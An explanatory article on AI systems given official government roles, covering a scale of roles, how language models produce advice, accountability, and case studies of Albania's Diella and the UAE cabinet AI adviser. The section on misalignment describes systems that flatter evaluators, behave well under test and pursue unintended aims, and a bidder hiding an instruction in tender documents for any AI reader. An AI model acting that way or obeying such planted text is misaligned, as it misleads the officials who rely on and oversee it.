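# AI systems in government posts and advisory roles

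## What counts as an official role for an AI system?

A minister who types a question into a chatbot and a cabinet that lists an AI system among its members are both taking advice from AI, but the procedure differs. No rule requires the minister to ask, nobody else has to know about the exchange, and the answer has no official weight. The cabinet has told the public that the system takes part in its work, so it has to decide which papers the system receives, when the system delivers its analysis, and what happens if ministers reject that analysis.

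An AI system has formal standing when a state body, by decree, rule or announcement, gives it a title, seat or vote, or requires officials to consult it. Such arrangements are few and recent. Albania has a virtual minister named Diella. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*). Kazakhstan's state fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented a digital board member with voting rights in *First in the Region* (2025). A minister's private question to an AI tool is informal use, because no rule requires the consultation and it gives the tool no place in the procedure.

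An AI system can have formal standing without legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property and appear in court. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant separately. In one of its examples, from maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, though nobody believes that the ship has a mind. The ship carries a liability but has hardly any rights. An AI system with a board vote and no property of its own would be the reverse case, since it would have a right but nothing a court could seize.

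### A scale of roles

Between the private chatbot and a machine that decides alone lie several intermediate roles. Six steps cover most of the ground.

| Role | Information the system receives | Place in the procedure | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tool | Whatever the official types or pastes in | None | None |
| Approved office software | Files that the employer allows it to read | None, though the employer sets terms of use | None; staff sign the work as their own |
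| Required source of analysis | The papers for every item under the rule | A fixed stage before the decision | Officials must obtain the analysis and may reject it |
| Advisory seat | Meeting papers, perhaps the discussion too | A standing place at each meeting | A public title, with no say in the result |
| Vote | The papers that other members get | Part of the count | A share of the decision |
| Power to decide | The whole case file | The last stage, unless a person can reverse it | The decision itself, in the state's name |

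Moving from a private account to approved software mostly changes what the system can read. An official with a private account has to paste documents in, possibly breaking confidentiality rules, while the approved version may be able to search the department's own files. Officials are allowed but not required to consult the approved software, so using it is still informal, as is using a private account.

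Formal standing begins at the third step, when a rule requires the analysis. A file without it is then incomplete, and an official who disagrees has a recorded analysis to disagree with. The Emirati government has since added a system that seems to be at about this step. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, 32 specialised AI advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the cabinet. The announcement mentions no duty on ministers to read the assessments or reply to them, so it is unclear how much the requirement binds anyone.

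A council seat gives an AI system a title and regular attendance. It also means that individual officials no longer choose which topics the system addresses. A minister using a chatbot decides what to ask it, whereas a council member can comment on anything on the agenda, including items on which nobody wanted a second opinion. Whether a given seat works this way depends on its rules. An advisory member that receives only a thin summary before each meeting may have less influence than office software with access to everything.

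If an AI system has a vote, its output counts even if it persuades nobody. On a board of nine, though, its vote settles the outcome only if the other eight members split four to four. That would happen about 27 per cent of the time if the eight voted by tossing coins, and far less often on a board whose members usually agree. An AI member's influence probably comes mostly from the analysis it circulates before anyone votes.

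Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promised Diella the last step, the power to decide. He told his party that decisions on public tenders would pass "into the hands of Diella", according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. An IT expert who spoke to the German broadcaster DW saw no public evidence that the system had become an autonomous decision-maker. A system's title can therefore imply a role several steps beyond the work it does.

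The mismatch can also run the other way. Software that applies benefit rules written by hand can come close to deciding individual claims, yet nobody calls it a minister. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses such software as its standard example of the simplest kind of government system. The paper also criticises earlier scales that sorted systems by whether they suggest a judgement, take over part of it or replace it, because a system that "suggests" might output a single risk score or several pages of argument. The same criticism applies to the six steps above, which describe the position but not the kind of system that fills it. The kind of system matters because an auditor can read hand-written rules line by line but cannot do that with a language model.

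The scale also does not capture the difference between what economists call formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. A committee that always adopts the recommendations it receives keeps its formal authority but may have lost real authority.

### How a language model produces advice

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text, and chatbots and AI advisers run on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer runs a huge number of examples through the program. A language model typically has to predict the next fragment of a text, and after each wrong prediction the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal settings, called weights. In post-training, the developer refines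 the program further, often by having people rate its answers and adjusting the weights to make the better-rated kinds of answer more likely. Training produces a very large set of tendencies, and neither stage has to give the program a rule such as "prefer the cheapest bid that meets the specification".

Officials usually use a model as part of a system, to which a supplier has added filters, search functions and access to files. When an official sends a question, the software typically combines it with the operator's instructions and any supplied documents. The model then extends this combined text piece by piece until the answer is complete. The model's training, the instructions, the documents and the question can each change the advice, as an invented procurement case illustrates.

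Suppose a transport ministry is buying forty buses. Bid A is cheaper and comes from a young domestic firm. Bid B comes from a large foreign manufacturer that built the current fleet. An official asks which bid offers better value for money.

If the training text held thousands of favourable articles about the manufacturer and almost nothing about the domestic firm, the system may rate Bid B as the safer choice even if nothing in the tender supports that. Language can add to the effect, because a young firm in a small country may have a record only in the local press, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systems perform worse in languages with little presence online.

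*The operator's instructions.* The operator is the organisation that sets the tool up, perhaps the supplier or the ministry's own IT department. It writes standing instructions, called a system prompt, that apply to every conversation and that users often never see. An instruction to compare costs over fifteen years, including fuel and repairs, could tip the answer towards Bid B, and one to give weight to domestic jobs could tip the answer away from it.

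Developers have published rules for cases where instructions conflict. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, gives each instruction a level of authority and directs the model to follow the higher one. A minister who uses a tool built on the model counts as a user, and ranks below both OpenAI and the business that built it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* likewise lists Anthropic, operators and end users as the parties that its Claude models serve. Many system prompts cover routine matters. The legal-affairs site Lawfare quotes one about when to leave out bullet points, but adds that prompts can change rapidly and that some developers keep theirs private.

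The model's training ended before the bids arrived, so the details in a sound answer have to come from documents that someone attached. If the file contains only the two bids, the model may recommend Bid A because of its price. An audit report on the young firm's late deliveries could change that recommendation, and the repair records of the present fleet could change it back. The Emirati cabinet's AI advisers draw on what Dubai Media Office calls "an approved set of inputs and sources", so whoever approves the set has considerable influence over the recommendations.

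An AI system's answer depends on what the user asks. "Which bid offers better value?" asks for a comparison, but if the user writes "Draft the case for Bid B", the system will argue for Bid B just as confidently. Someone who reads only the finished memo cannot tell which request produced it.

Even with all four held constant, the answer can vary from one attempt to the next. Asking the system to explain its recommendation is of limited help, because the explanation is also generated text. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that such explanations can sound authoritative even when they don't reflect the actual basis of the output.

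### Misalignment, error, bias and manipulation

Suppose the system recommended Bid B when Bid A was better. The mistake could have any of four different causes, and the memo the official receives might read the same in every case.

The simplest possibility is ordinary error, where the system misreads a price or invents a safety certificate that the manufacturer does not hold. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the term "pure malfunction" for a system that stops working as intended without being misaligned. An isolated error of this sort might as easily have helped Bid A.

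A model can learn from its training data to favour certain bidders, even if nobody intended it to. If large manufacturers won most of the past contracts in that data, the model may favour them in tender after tender.

In cases of manipulation, someone intends the outcome. A bidder might hide a sentence in its tender documents that tells any AI reader to rank the bid first, or an employee of the system's supplier might alter the system prompt. The system may then be working as designed, but on input that someone has tampered with.

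A misaligned system is one whose behaviour serves aims other than those its developers and users intend, whether or not it hides this. Training can produce such aims by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this happens. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making them more accurate. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the program still went to the old spot. In the first way, a procurement adviser trained on officials' approval might come to recommend whatever the ministry already favoured and give persuasive reasons for it.

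The border between bias and misalignment is not sharp. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment as harm that a system causes knowingly and against the developer's intent, but it uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include a learned "instinctive" bias. By that definition, the lean towards large manufacturers might qualify. A narrower definition seems more useful for advice to governments, because a merely biased adviser leans the same way whether or not it is being tested, while a capable adviser with a wrong aim could adapt its recommendations to that aim. It might, for example, give excellent advice during a trial period. This is a practical worry because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

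Shah and colleagues also measure misalignment against what the developer intended, so their definition does not cover a government supplier that deliberately biases its model towards its own products. Such a model does what its developer wants but fails the ministry. Because a person chose the bias, it should be classed with manipulation.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues recommend addressing mistakes with ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged introduction. For misalignment, they add a second line of defence that treats the system like an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access. A cabinet seat, however, tends to increase a system's access.

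### Accountability and automation bias

The ministry has bought the wrong buses, and someone has to answer for it, whatever caused the bad recommendation. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which divides accountability into parts that can be checked separately. Someone must answer for the decision, here the minister or the procurement office. They must answer to a forum, such as parliament, a court or the audit office, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The account must cover their conduct, here both the choice of Bid B and the decision to rely on the system. Consequences must be possible, from bad publicity to a fine or a resignation, even if none follows.

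Bovens insists that accountability requires possible consequences, since without them an official is only supplying information. Publishing an AI system's analysis would therefore fall short of accountability too. A language model can produce reasons and respond to a committee's questions, but it has no career or reputation to lose, so a ministerial title does not make it accountable. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes an Albanian decree that makes the prime minister responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the AI system Diella.

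A human who answers for a decision is supposed to have examined it, but automation bias can interfere with that. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available information shows it to be wrong. Trusting a recommendation that later turns out badly counts only if contrary evidence was available at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises studies of aviation and monitoring tasks in which people acted on a system's wrong advice and also overlooked problems that the system failed to flag. The official who picks Bid B with the fleet's dismal repair records on the desk would be acting on wrong advice.

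The same publication cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Labelling data is very different from running a ministry, where officials have staff and more at stake. But giving an AI system an official role could plausibly increase the effort needed to reject its advice. A minister can ignore a chatbot with no effort, but may have to write a reply and argue with colleagues to reject an analysis that the rules require.

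## What did Albania appoint, and what has Diella decided?

Albania's government has given Diella a minister's title, but no public evidence shows that the system has decided, or even scored, a tender. In November 2026, fourteen months after announcing the appointment, Prime Minister Edi Rama said his government was ready to start building the procurement system that Diella would run. So far, the public can use Diella only as a chatbot on a government website.

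### From chatbot to cabinet

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun, went online in January 2025 on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians request certificates and other public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI language models through its Azure cloud. AKSHI's staff wrote the workflows that guide its answers. The first version communicated with users by text and directed them to the right service. A later version added a voice and an animated woman in the traditional dress of Zadrima, a region in northern Albania.

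By mid-2025 Diella had helped users access more than 36,000 documents, but the portal's existing software still produced them.

On 11 September 2025 Rama presented his fourth cabinet, which included Diella, to his Socialist Party. bne IntelliNews reported that the virtual minister would oversee all public procurement, the process by which the state chooses the companies that build its roads and supply its hospitals. Rama pledged that the system would help make public tenders "100 per cent free of corruption" (CP24, 2025). On 12 September President Bajram Begaj signed a decree that named Rama prime minister and gave him responsibility for Diella.

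Parliament met on 18 September to debate the new government's programme. Rama called Diella the "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence" and announced a unit called AI 4, with a mandate to bring AI into every part of the administration. He then asked parliament to let the avatar speak during his time because, according to the Albanian Government's published text, Diella had no other opportunity to address the chamber. The human ministers were to present their areas one by one.

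In the video speech, the avatar asked lawmakers to judge it by its function and not by its origin (DW, *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister*, 2025). *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) also quotes it as saying that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and many walked out. The session ended after 25 minutes. Eighty-two Socialists voted for the government, while the opposition, still protesting, did not vote.

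Artan Fuga, a communications professor and member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, told DW that the video was a distraction. The opposition had come to dispute the government's legitimacy and programme but argued about an avatar instead. The loss of that debate may be Diella's largest effect on Albanian government to date, and it required no artificial intelligence beyond an animated figure and a script.

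### What the decree says

Accounts of the decree of 12 September differ on which article mentions Diella and whether that article concerns a minister or a ministry. Tirana Times puts the clause in Article 3. The president's office, whose statement should settle the article number, refers to Article 2 in Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*. DW reports that Rama is responsible for a "virtual minister", but in the Albanian Government's official cabinet list he is responsible for setting up and running a "virtual Ministry of Artificial Intelligence" called Diella.

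The clause gives an existing officeholder the job of setting up an office and making it work, so it appoints nobody. The president's office similarly described it as assigning the prime minister "a specific function". When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he did not call Diella's role a ministerial post, according to the Denver Gazette.

A few days later Begaj decreed the appointment of sixteen ministers, and Diella was not among them. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* attributes the omission to the earlier decree, which had already placed Diella under the prime minister. The earlier decree also meant that the president did not have to certify that software could be a minister. The sixteen ministers later swore an oath with a hand on the constitution. Two weeks into the arrangement, Kayser-Bril concluded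 that Diella was not really part of the government.

Critics argue that Diella could not be a minister under the constitution. DW reads Article 100 as requiring every member of the Council of Ministers, the cabinet, to be a natural person, someone who can deliberate, vote, and bear moral and political responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told the broadcaster that the constitutional meaning of "minister" cannot be separated from a physical person who is accountable to citizens. The line about chromosomes and flesh is a reply of sorts, but it relies on the assumption that whatever the constitution does not explicitly ban is allowed. It also does not address the main objection, which is that software would not be accountable to anyone, even if it could perhaps imitate deliberation and engineers could certainly make it cast a vote.

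Hazizaj's Article 100 argument is probably right about Diella's title, but it does little to undermine the decree, which gives a responsibility to Rama, a natural person. A court could accept the whole argument and still uphold Article 2. The trade-off is that Article 2 gives Diella no vote in cabinet and no power to sign anything. Diella has formal standing, because the prime minister announced its title and a decree names it, but no procedure gives the title a defined role.

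### The lawsuit over Diella's face

The title of minister has mattered a good deal to Anila Bisha, the Albanian actor who lent the avatar her face and voice. Bisha, whose career spans almost forty years, was at home with her family on 11 September 2025, watching Rama present his cabinet, when she saw the avatar introduced as a minister.

Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Bisha is suing the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama, and a private company involved in producing the avatar, and wants €1 million in moral damages. In her court filing, she says that her contract, which dates from December 2024, covered one year's use of her face and voice for the e-Albania assistant. She says nobody told her about a ministerial role. The government says the claim has no basis and that the court must decide.

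Elton Peppo, who teaches law at the University of Tirana, sees the case as a matter of personal data. Albanian law treats a person's image and voice as personal data, and he considers any use beyond the agreed purpose or period a breach. The government could argue that the purpose has not changed because the minister is still the e-Albania assistant under a new title. That defence would be awkward because the government publicly presented Diella as a new cabinet member. Bisha may find it easier to show a breach of the agreed period, if officials kept using her likeness after December 2025.

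She also asked the Administrative Court to suspend the use of her face and voice until a final ruling, and the court scheduled a hearing for 23 February 2026. The outcome is unclear. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), published in August, reports the lawsuit's claim and the government's denial but no ruling.

### Who would decide the tenders

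Rama first spoke of handing tender decisions to Diella. But later, at an event for the thirtieth anniversary of public procurement in Albania, he said that "the final decision will continue to be made by the competent commission", using information that Diella provides, according to the text on the Albanian Government's website. Top Channel's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* (2026) reported that on 17 November 2026 he repeated that humans would make the decisions.

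This weakens the pledge of tenders wholly free of corruption. The pledge made some sense if a machine was going to pick the winner, since a machine has no use for a bribe. If a commission of officials picks the winner, someone can still bribe or threaten them. Diella could make the bribe harder to hide, which would be valuable but much less than the pledge promised.

Still, the commission might keep less than the phrase "final decision" suggests. At a press conference on procurement, whose text the Albanian Government also published, Rama listed the work he expects Diella to take over:

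- gathering each company's documents from more than 40 public registries, so that bidders no longer have to collect certificates
- drafting the technical specifications, which state what the winning product must be able to do
- calculating the "limit fund", the ceiling on what the state will pay
- reviewing and evaluating the offers

Several of these tasks can decide a tender before any commission meets. If the ministry from the earlier bus example specifies a type of battery that only one manufacturer makes, the commission will have only one valid bid and will be correct to accept it. A price ceiling set too low similarly excludes every bidder with higher costs. A commission that receives the specifications, price ceiling and ranking already completed would have formal authority over the award, but much of the real authority would lie with Diella and the people who configure it.

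At the anniversary event, Rama spoke of "a very high percentage of the workflow no longer involving human intervention". How much the commission could still change would depend on how much time its members have, which documents they see, and whether they must justify departing from Diella's ranking. IntelliNews noted in August 2026 that the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

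### The timetable

At the same anniversary event, Rama said Albania was "at an advanced stage" of moving the whole procurement process to AI. His more detailed statements suggest an earlier stage. At the press conference, which drew on full-year figures for 2025, he said local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications for the new system. The World Bank had reviewed them and, a few days earlier, issued its "no objection", the clearance it gives to projects it helps finance. He said Albania was now ready to start building the system.

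In July 2026 Rama said he expected a first test of the AI procurement system in 2027 and possible use from 2028, according to Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026).

The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has set her own target for starting to use AI in procurement, but reports of the date conflict. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, dated 7 October 2026, says in its headline that use will begin "within autumn", which suggests autumn 2026. An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the target as autumn of the following year. Ibrahimaj announced it at the signing of an agreement for UNOPS, the United Nations agency for procurement and project services, to support Albania's central purchasing body for six months. In November 2026, Rama described UNOPS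 as already assisting that body, so the signing probably took place that October, which would make the target autumn 2027. That would fit Rama's plan for a test in 2027, but not his date for regular use.

On 17 November 2026 the government launched what it calls the new model of centralised procurement. A specialised agency, the Central Purchasing Operator, now buys for the ministries, which no longer run tenders themselves. Local governments may join if they choose. Diella presented the model in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* (2026). Rama said in his speech that Albania was ready to begin work on the new electronic procurement system and that Diella was preparing to offer solutions for every step in the process. The official text is in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

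If the government was only ready to begin building that system in November 2026, the system cannot have evaluated any tenders before then. It seems unlikely that AKSHI used another AI tool in procurement without announcing it, because the government has publicised Diella at every opportunity and would have had little reason to keep quiet about a success.

### Gjoni and the 83 assistants

Rama announced a companion for Diella at the November launch. It is called "Gjoni", a common Albanian man's name, and will handle a series of procurement processes. Albeu.com's *Pas “Diellës”, krijohet “Gjoni”* (2026) reports in its headline that Gjoni has been created, but quotes Rama as saying that Gjoni will appear soon. Rama did not say which processes it would handle or why they need a second system. He looked forward to a time when the two would be much more in command of the process.

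In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants for members of parliament. His party holds 83 seats. No sign has emerged that any member uses one. Rama did not mention the assistants at the anniversary event or the press conference, although he spoke at length at both about what Diella would do. Until a member of parliament shows one working, they are best treated as announced but not delivered.

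Diella's reputation abroad far exceeds its record so far. In February 2026 it won an award for government innovation at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 entries. That same month, Shehu described it as still technically a chatbot.

### The case for the project

Parts of Rama's case are sensible, and the case does not depend on Diella being a minister. He says an "overwhelming density of personal connections" makes it hard to build an impartial state anywhere in the region. An official who evaluates bids may well know some of the bidders or their relatives. Software that pulls a company's tax record directly from the registry gives that official fewer chances to lose an inconvenient document or accept a forged one.

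He also argues that many failures in procurement come from a lack of expertise rather than corruption. Thousands of tenders a year involve thousands of people, who have to be competent as well as honest. Concentrating the work in one specialised agency, with software to help draft the documents, would reduce the number of people who need rare skills. The plan would also save businesses the staff hours they now spend collecting certificates that the state already holds, by letting them release the data with one click.

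Rama's most important argument is that the process will be auditable. Sceptics, including Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, have objected that people can manipulate algorithms too. Rama replies that every step will leave a trace, that the process will still meet all legal documentation requirements, and that anyone with a complaint will be able to check it by hand. In November he described losing bidders checking the sheets of a tender one by one until they were satisfied that the winner deserved to win. If this works as described, it would be better than what many human commissions offer, because a commission's real reasons may never be recorded.

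The value of the promise depends on the task. When Diella fetches a certificate from a registry, a bidder can check it fully by comparing the copy with the original. But if a language model scores the quality of a maintenance plan, the file will show the score and perhaps some generated reasons, which may not be the real ones. A bidder could read the whole file and still not know why it lost. The government has not said which tasks it would give to language models and which to ordinary software with fixed rules, although auditability depends heavily on that choice.

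Rama also pointed to Albania's existing procurement record. By his figures, tenders negotiated without prior notice or competition fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the most recent full year. Contracts with only one bidder made up 23 per cent of the total in Albania in 2025, compared with 32.3 per cent in the European Union. SIGMA, a joint programme of the OECD and the European Union that assesses public administrations, gave Albanian procurement 81 points out of 100, the best result in the region.

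The government chose these indicators, and a tender with three bidders can still be rigged. But if the indicators show real progress, ordinary reform achieved it before Diella had any part in tenders. Anyone who later credits Diella will have to show that these numbers have improved further, and separate its effect from that of the Central Purchasing Operator, which takes tenders away from ministers with or without AI.

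### What the critics say

The objections come from lawyers, engineers and political opponents, who are worried about rather different things. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the opposition Democratic Party's group in parliament, called Diella "a propaganda fantasy" and a façade for government theft. Hazizaj's complaint is about missing law. He told DW that the existing statutes on data protection and the civil service touch only the edges of the problem, and define neither how an AI system may operate in government nor who is legally accountable for what it does. (The general law on that question comes later.)

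The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told the broadcaster that AI could support government decisions, with proper training and monitoring. But he is concerned that outsiders don't know what data Diella relies on or who maintains it. By October 2025 the government had given no details of the training data, the code or the human supervision. Semanaj wants investment in oversight to grow along with investment in AI.

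Fuga's worry is the broadest. Besides the distraction in parliament, he fears that citizens will be told they no longer need to control the government through elections and parliament because a pure intelligence can do it for them. He thinks that algorithms process information but cannot weigh moral consequences, and that putting technical rationality above political accountability could erase democracy.

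In his later statements, Rama no longer claims that the machine will decide, which makes Fuga's warning much weaker, at least for now. The statements do less to address Semanaj's objection. The government could easily answer it by publishing the technical specifications it sent to the World Bank, along with a description of the models and of who may change them. Until it publishes something like this, Rama's case rests on the design of a future system that outsiders cannot examine.

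### The investigation of AKSHI

On 16 December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, announced the findings of a corruption investigation into tenders at AKSHI, the agency that built and oversees Diella. Tirana Times reported that two senior officials were under house arrest and two businessmen were wanted.

The case covers 19 procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the participants chose winners in advance, inflated tender values and steered the money to companies connected with the two businessmen. They also allege threats and violence against competitors, including a case in which members of the group held a businessman captive to make him drop his challenge to a tender. French authorities arrested one of the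 two wanted men in July 2026, and Albanian authorities arrested the other in August.

These remain allegations. In August 2026 IntelliNews, drawing on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reported that AKSHI's director and deputy director faced charges of violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. Prosecutors had not indicted anyone. A court had approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, though an appeals court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reported that the former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, was still under investigation on 12 October 2026. By then she had to report to prosecutors twice a month.

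Rama has defended AKSHI's former head. When he introduced her successor, Igli Tafa, to the agency's staff, he called her one of the most dedicated public servants in the country and said he hoped she would "emerge clean", but added that this was for the justice system to determine (Media and Information Agency, *Presentation of the New Head of the National Agency for Information Society*). He complained that the investigators were presuming guilt. He has since set up a state-owned company, Albanian Digital Solutions, to work alongside AKSHI and recruit specialists for the procurement project and others. It is unclear which of the two will maintain Diella.

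IntelliNews notes that the development of Diella was not among the suspect tenders, so the case gives no reason to think that anyone has tampered with the chatbot. But the allegations describe how people rig Albanian tenders, which raises the question of which methods the planned system would stop.

Diella might prevent some of the suspected abuses. Prosecutors suspect that officials wrote tender criteria to suit certain companies. Software that drafts specifications from market research would make this harder, provided the same officials could not edit the specifications or the software's instructions. An automatic estimate of the ceiling price could expose inflated values. But some of the AKSHI contracts went through procedures that the state treats as secret, and it is hard to see how the public could review those by hand.

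The violence is the bigger problem because Rama's main safeguard relies on losing bidders to check the sheets and complain if something is wrong. Prosecutors allege that businesses challenging AKSHI tenders were pressured into withdrawing their complaints. A complete record is of little use to a company that is afraid to complain, so the safeguard would need another reader who does not compete for contracts, such as an auditor or a prosecutor.

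## What seats have the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan given to AI systems?

The United Arab Emirates has given an AI system an advisory seat in its cabinet, and Kazakhstan has given one a voting seat on the board of its state fund. On paper, both have more to do than Diella, whose title comes with no defined procedure. It is hard to tell how much they do in practice, because no public record shows the Emirati system making a recommendation to the cabinet or the Kazakh one casting a vote.

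### The Emirati advisory member

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Emirati prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced the advisory cabinet seat on X on 20 June 2025, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*. The "National Artificial Intelligence System" was also to join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle* lists its tasks as supporting decisions, analysing them in real time, offering technical advice and making policies more efficient. This list could describe a search tool that answers ministers' questions or a system that comments on every item before anyone speaks.

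The AI system's seat on the Ministerial Development Council may matter more than its seat in the cabinet. The council reviews policies, legislation and strategies from federal bodies and makes recommendations to the cabinet, so advice from the system that shapes those recommendations reaches the cabinet as the view of ministers. In April 2026 the prime minister renamed it the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The council that the system advises now also supervises the spread of AI through the federal government, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*.

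It is unclear whether the system took up its seats on time. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that the system has been an advisory member of all federal boards since January 2026. This is weak evidence, because the article names no board or meeting and the newsletter discloses that it uses AI to help write its articles. No public record shows which meetings the system joined in the first eight months of 2026 or what it advised.

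Better evidence dates from 2 September 2026, when the cabinet approved the launch of the Cabinet AI Advisor, the system of 32 specialised advisers mentioned earlier. It serves the cabinet and the renamed ministerial council. The government has not said whether the advisor is the National Artificial Intelligence System under a new name, a part of that system or a replacement for it.

Besides assessing the impact of each proposal, the Advisor connects new topics to relevant past cabinet decisions and presents a final recommendation on each subject, according to The National (2026). It also monitors what happens to decisions afterwards. It therefore seems to use at least the proposals, earlier decisions and the approved outside sources. Whether it reads each file in full is not public.

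In 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), AI expert Sami Abdelnour said that some assistants in such a system could estimate what a policy costs the budget while others simultaneously looked at jobs, families or climate goals. Working in parallel would plausibly save weeks, since today a file might pass from one team to the next. But somebody has to combine the separate assessments into one final recommendation, which means deciding how much extra cost a social benefit is worth. Ministers normally make that judgement, and the government has not said who makes it in the system.

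Abdelnour says that people remain responsible for checking the inputs, weighing political and ethical questions, and answering for the final decision. Emirati specialists quoted in Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026) likewise expect the system to support ministers without replacing them. One of them, Sultan Al Raisi, wants clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability as AI's role in policy grows. He spoke as a member of a national experts programme, in an article from the state news agency, so the request does not come from an opponent of the project.

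No such rules are public yet. The official statement promises to keep matters before the cabinet confidential but does not mention whether the minutes record the system's advice or a minister's reasons for rejecting it. Cabinets usually keep human advice secret too, but outsiders cannot tell whether ministers ignore the system's recommendations or usually follow them without at least a count of how often they depart from them.

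At the same meeting the cabinet approved a system that could matter more than the Advisor. Dubai Media Office describes it as a system "to issue Cabinet decisions, within a governed framework", with support from AI agents and the Advisor, for continuity and speed. This probably means that ministers can approve decisions between meetings, with software preparing and circulating the papers, though read literally it could mean that AI helps to make the decisions. Even if the software only handles the papers, ministers would discuss decisions less, and a minister approving an item alone might have little information besides the AI's recommendation.

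AI systems also advise government below the federal level. In September 2026 the Executive Council of Abu Dhabi, the government of the largest emirate, held its first meeting with an AI platform of this kind, and AI tools shaped the discussion of key public programmes, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). The council approved an expansion of the emirate's Liveability Strategy and a nursery project. No public evidence shows whether the platform changed either decision.

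### Drafting laws and running services

The Emirates approved a separate system for legislation in April 2025, two months before announcing the advisory seat. According to Dubai Media Office, the cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring all federal and local laws together in one plan and use AI to connect them to court rulings, official procedures and public services. With these links, a drafter who wants to change a licensing rule could find the other laws that mention the licence, the judgments that interpret it and the offices that issue it. This work is useful and people often do it badly, and a lawyer can check each link against the source.

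The best-known claim about this system, that it speeds up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent, is an aim rather than a measured result. In June 2025, Middle East AI News reported that the system had already demonstrated this, after a successful trial in the cabinet. The cabinet had approved the office only about two months earlier, which is hardly enough time to take many laws from research to enactment. The newsletter's 2026 article on the renamed council went back to describing the figure as the project's purpose, but its report on the September 2026 launch again presented it as achieved.

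The figure is also ambiguous. If a law normally takes ten months, a 70 per cent saving in time would bring it down to three, while working 70 per cent faster would bring it down to about six. Because the claim is "up to" 70 per cent, it could be true even if most laws took as long as before. If drafting and research take four of the ten months, and consultation and approval take the other six, software that did the drafting and research instantly would save only 40 per cent. To save 70 per cent, officials would also have to shorten consultation and approval, the stages where people catch mistakes. Evaluating the claim would require a list of laws with dates for each stage, before and after the introduction of AI, but no such list is public.

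In April 2026 the UAE government set a much larger target: to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. An AI agent carries out a chain of steps towards a goal, rather than just answering a single request as a chatbot does. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* refers to "autonomous execution and decision-making". In May the cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase, and 24.ae reports a plan to train 80,000 federal employees. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved a further platform in late November.

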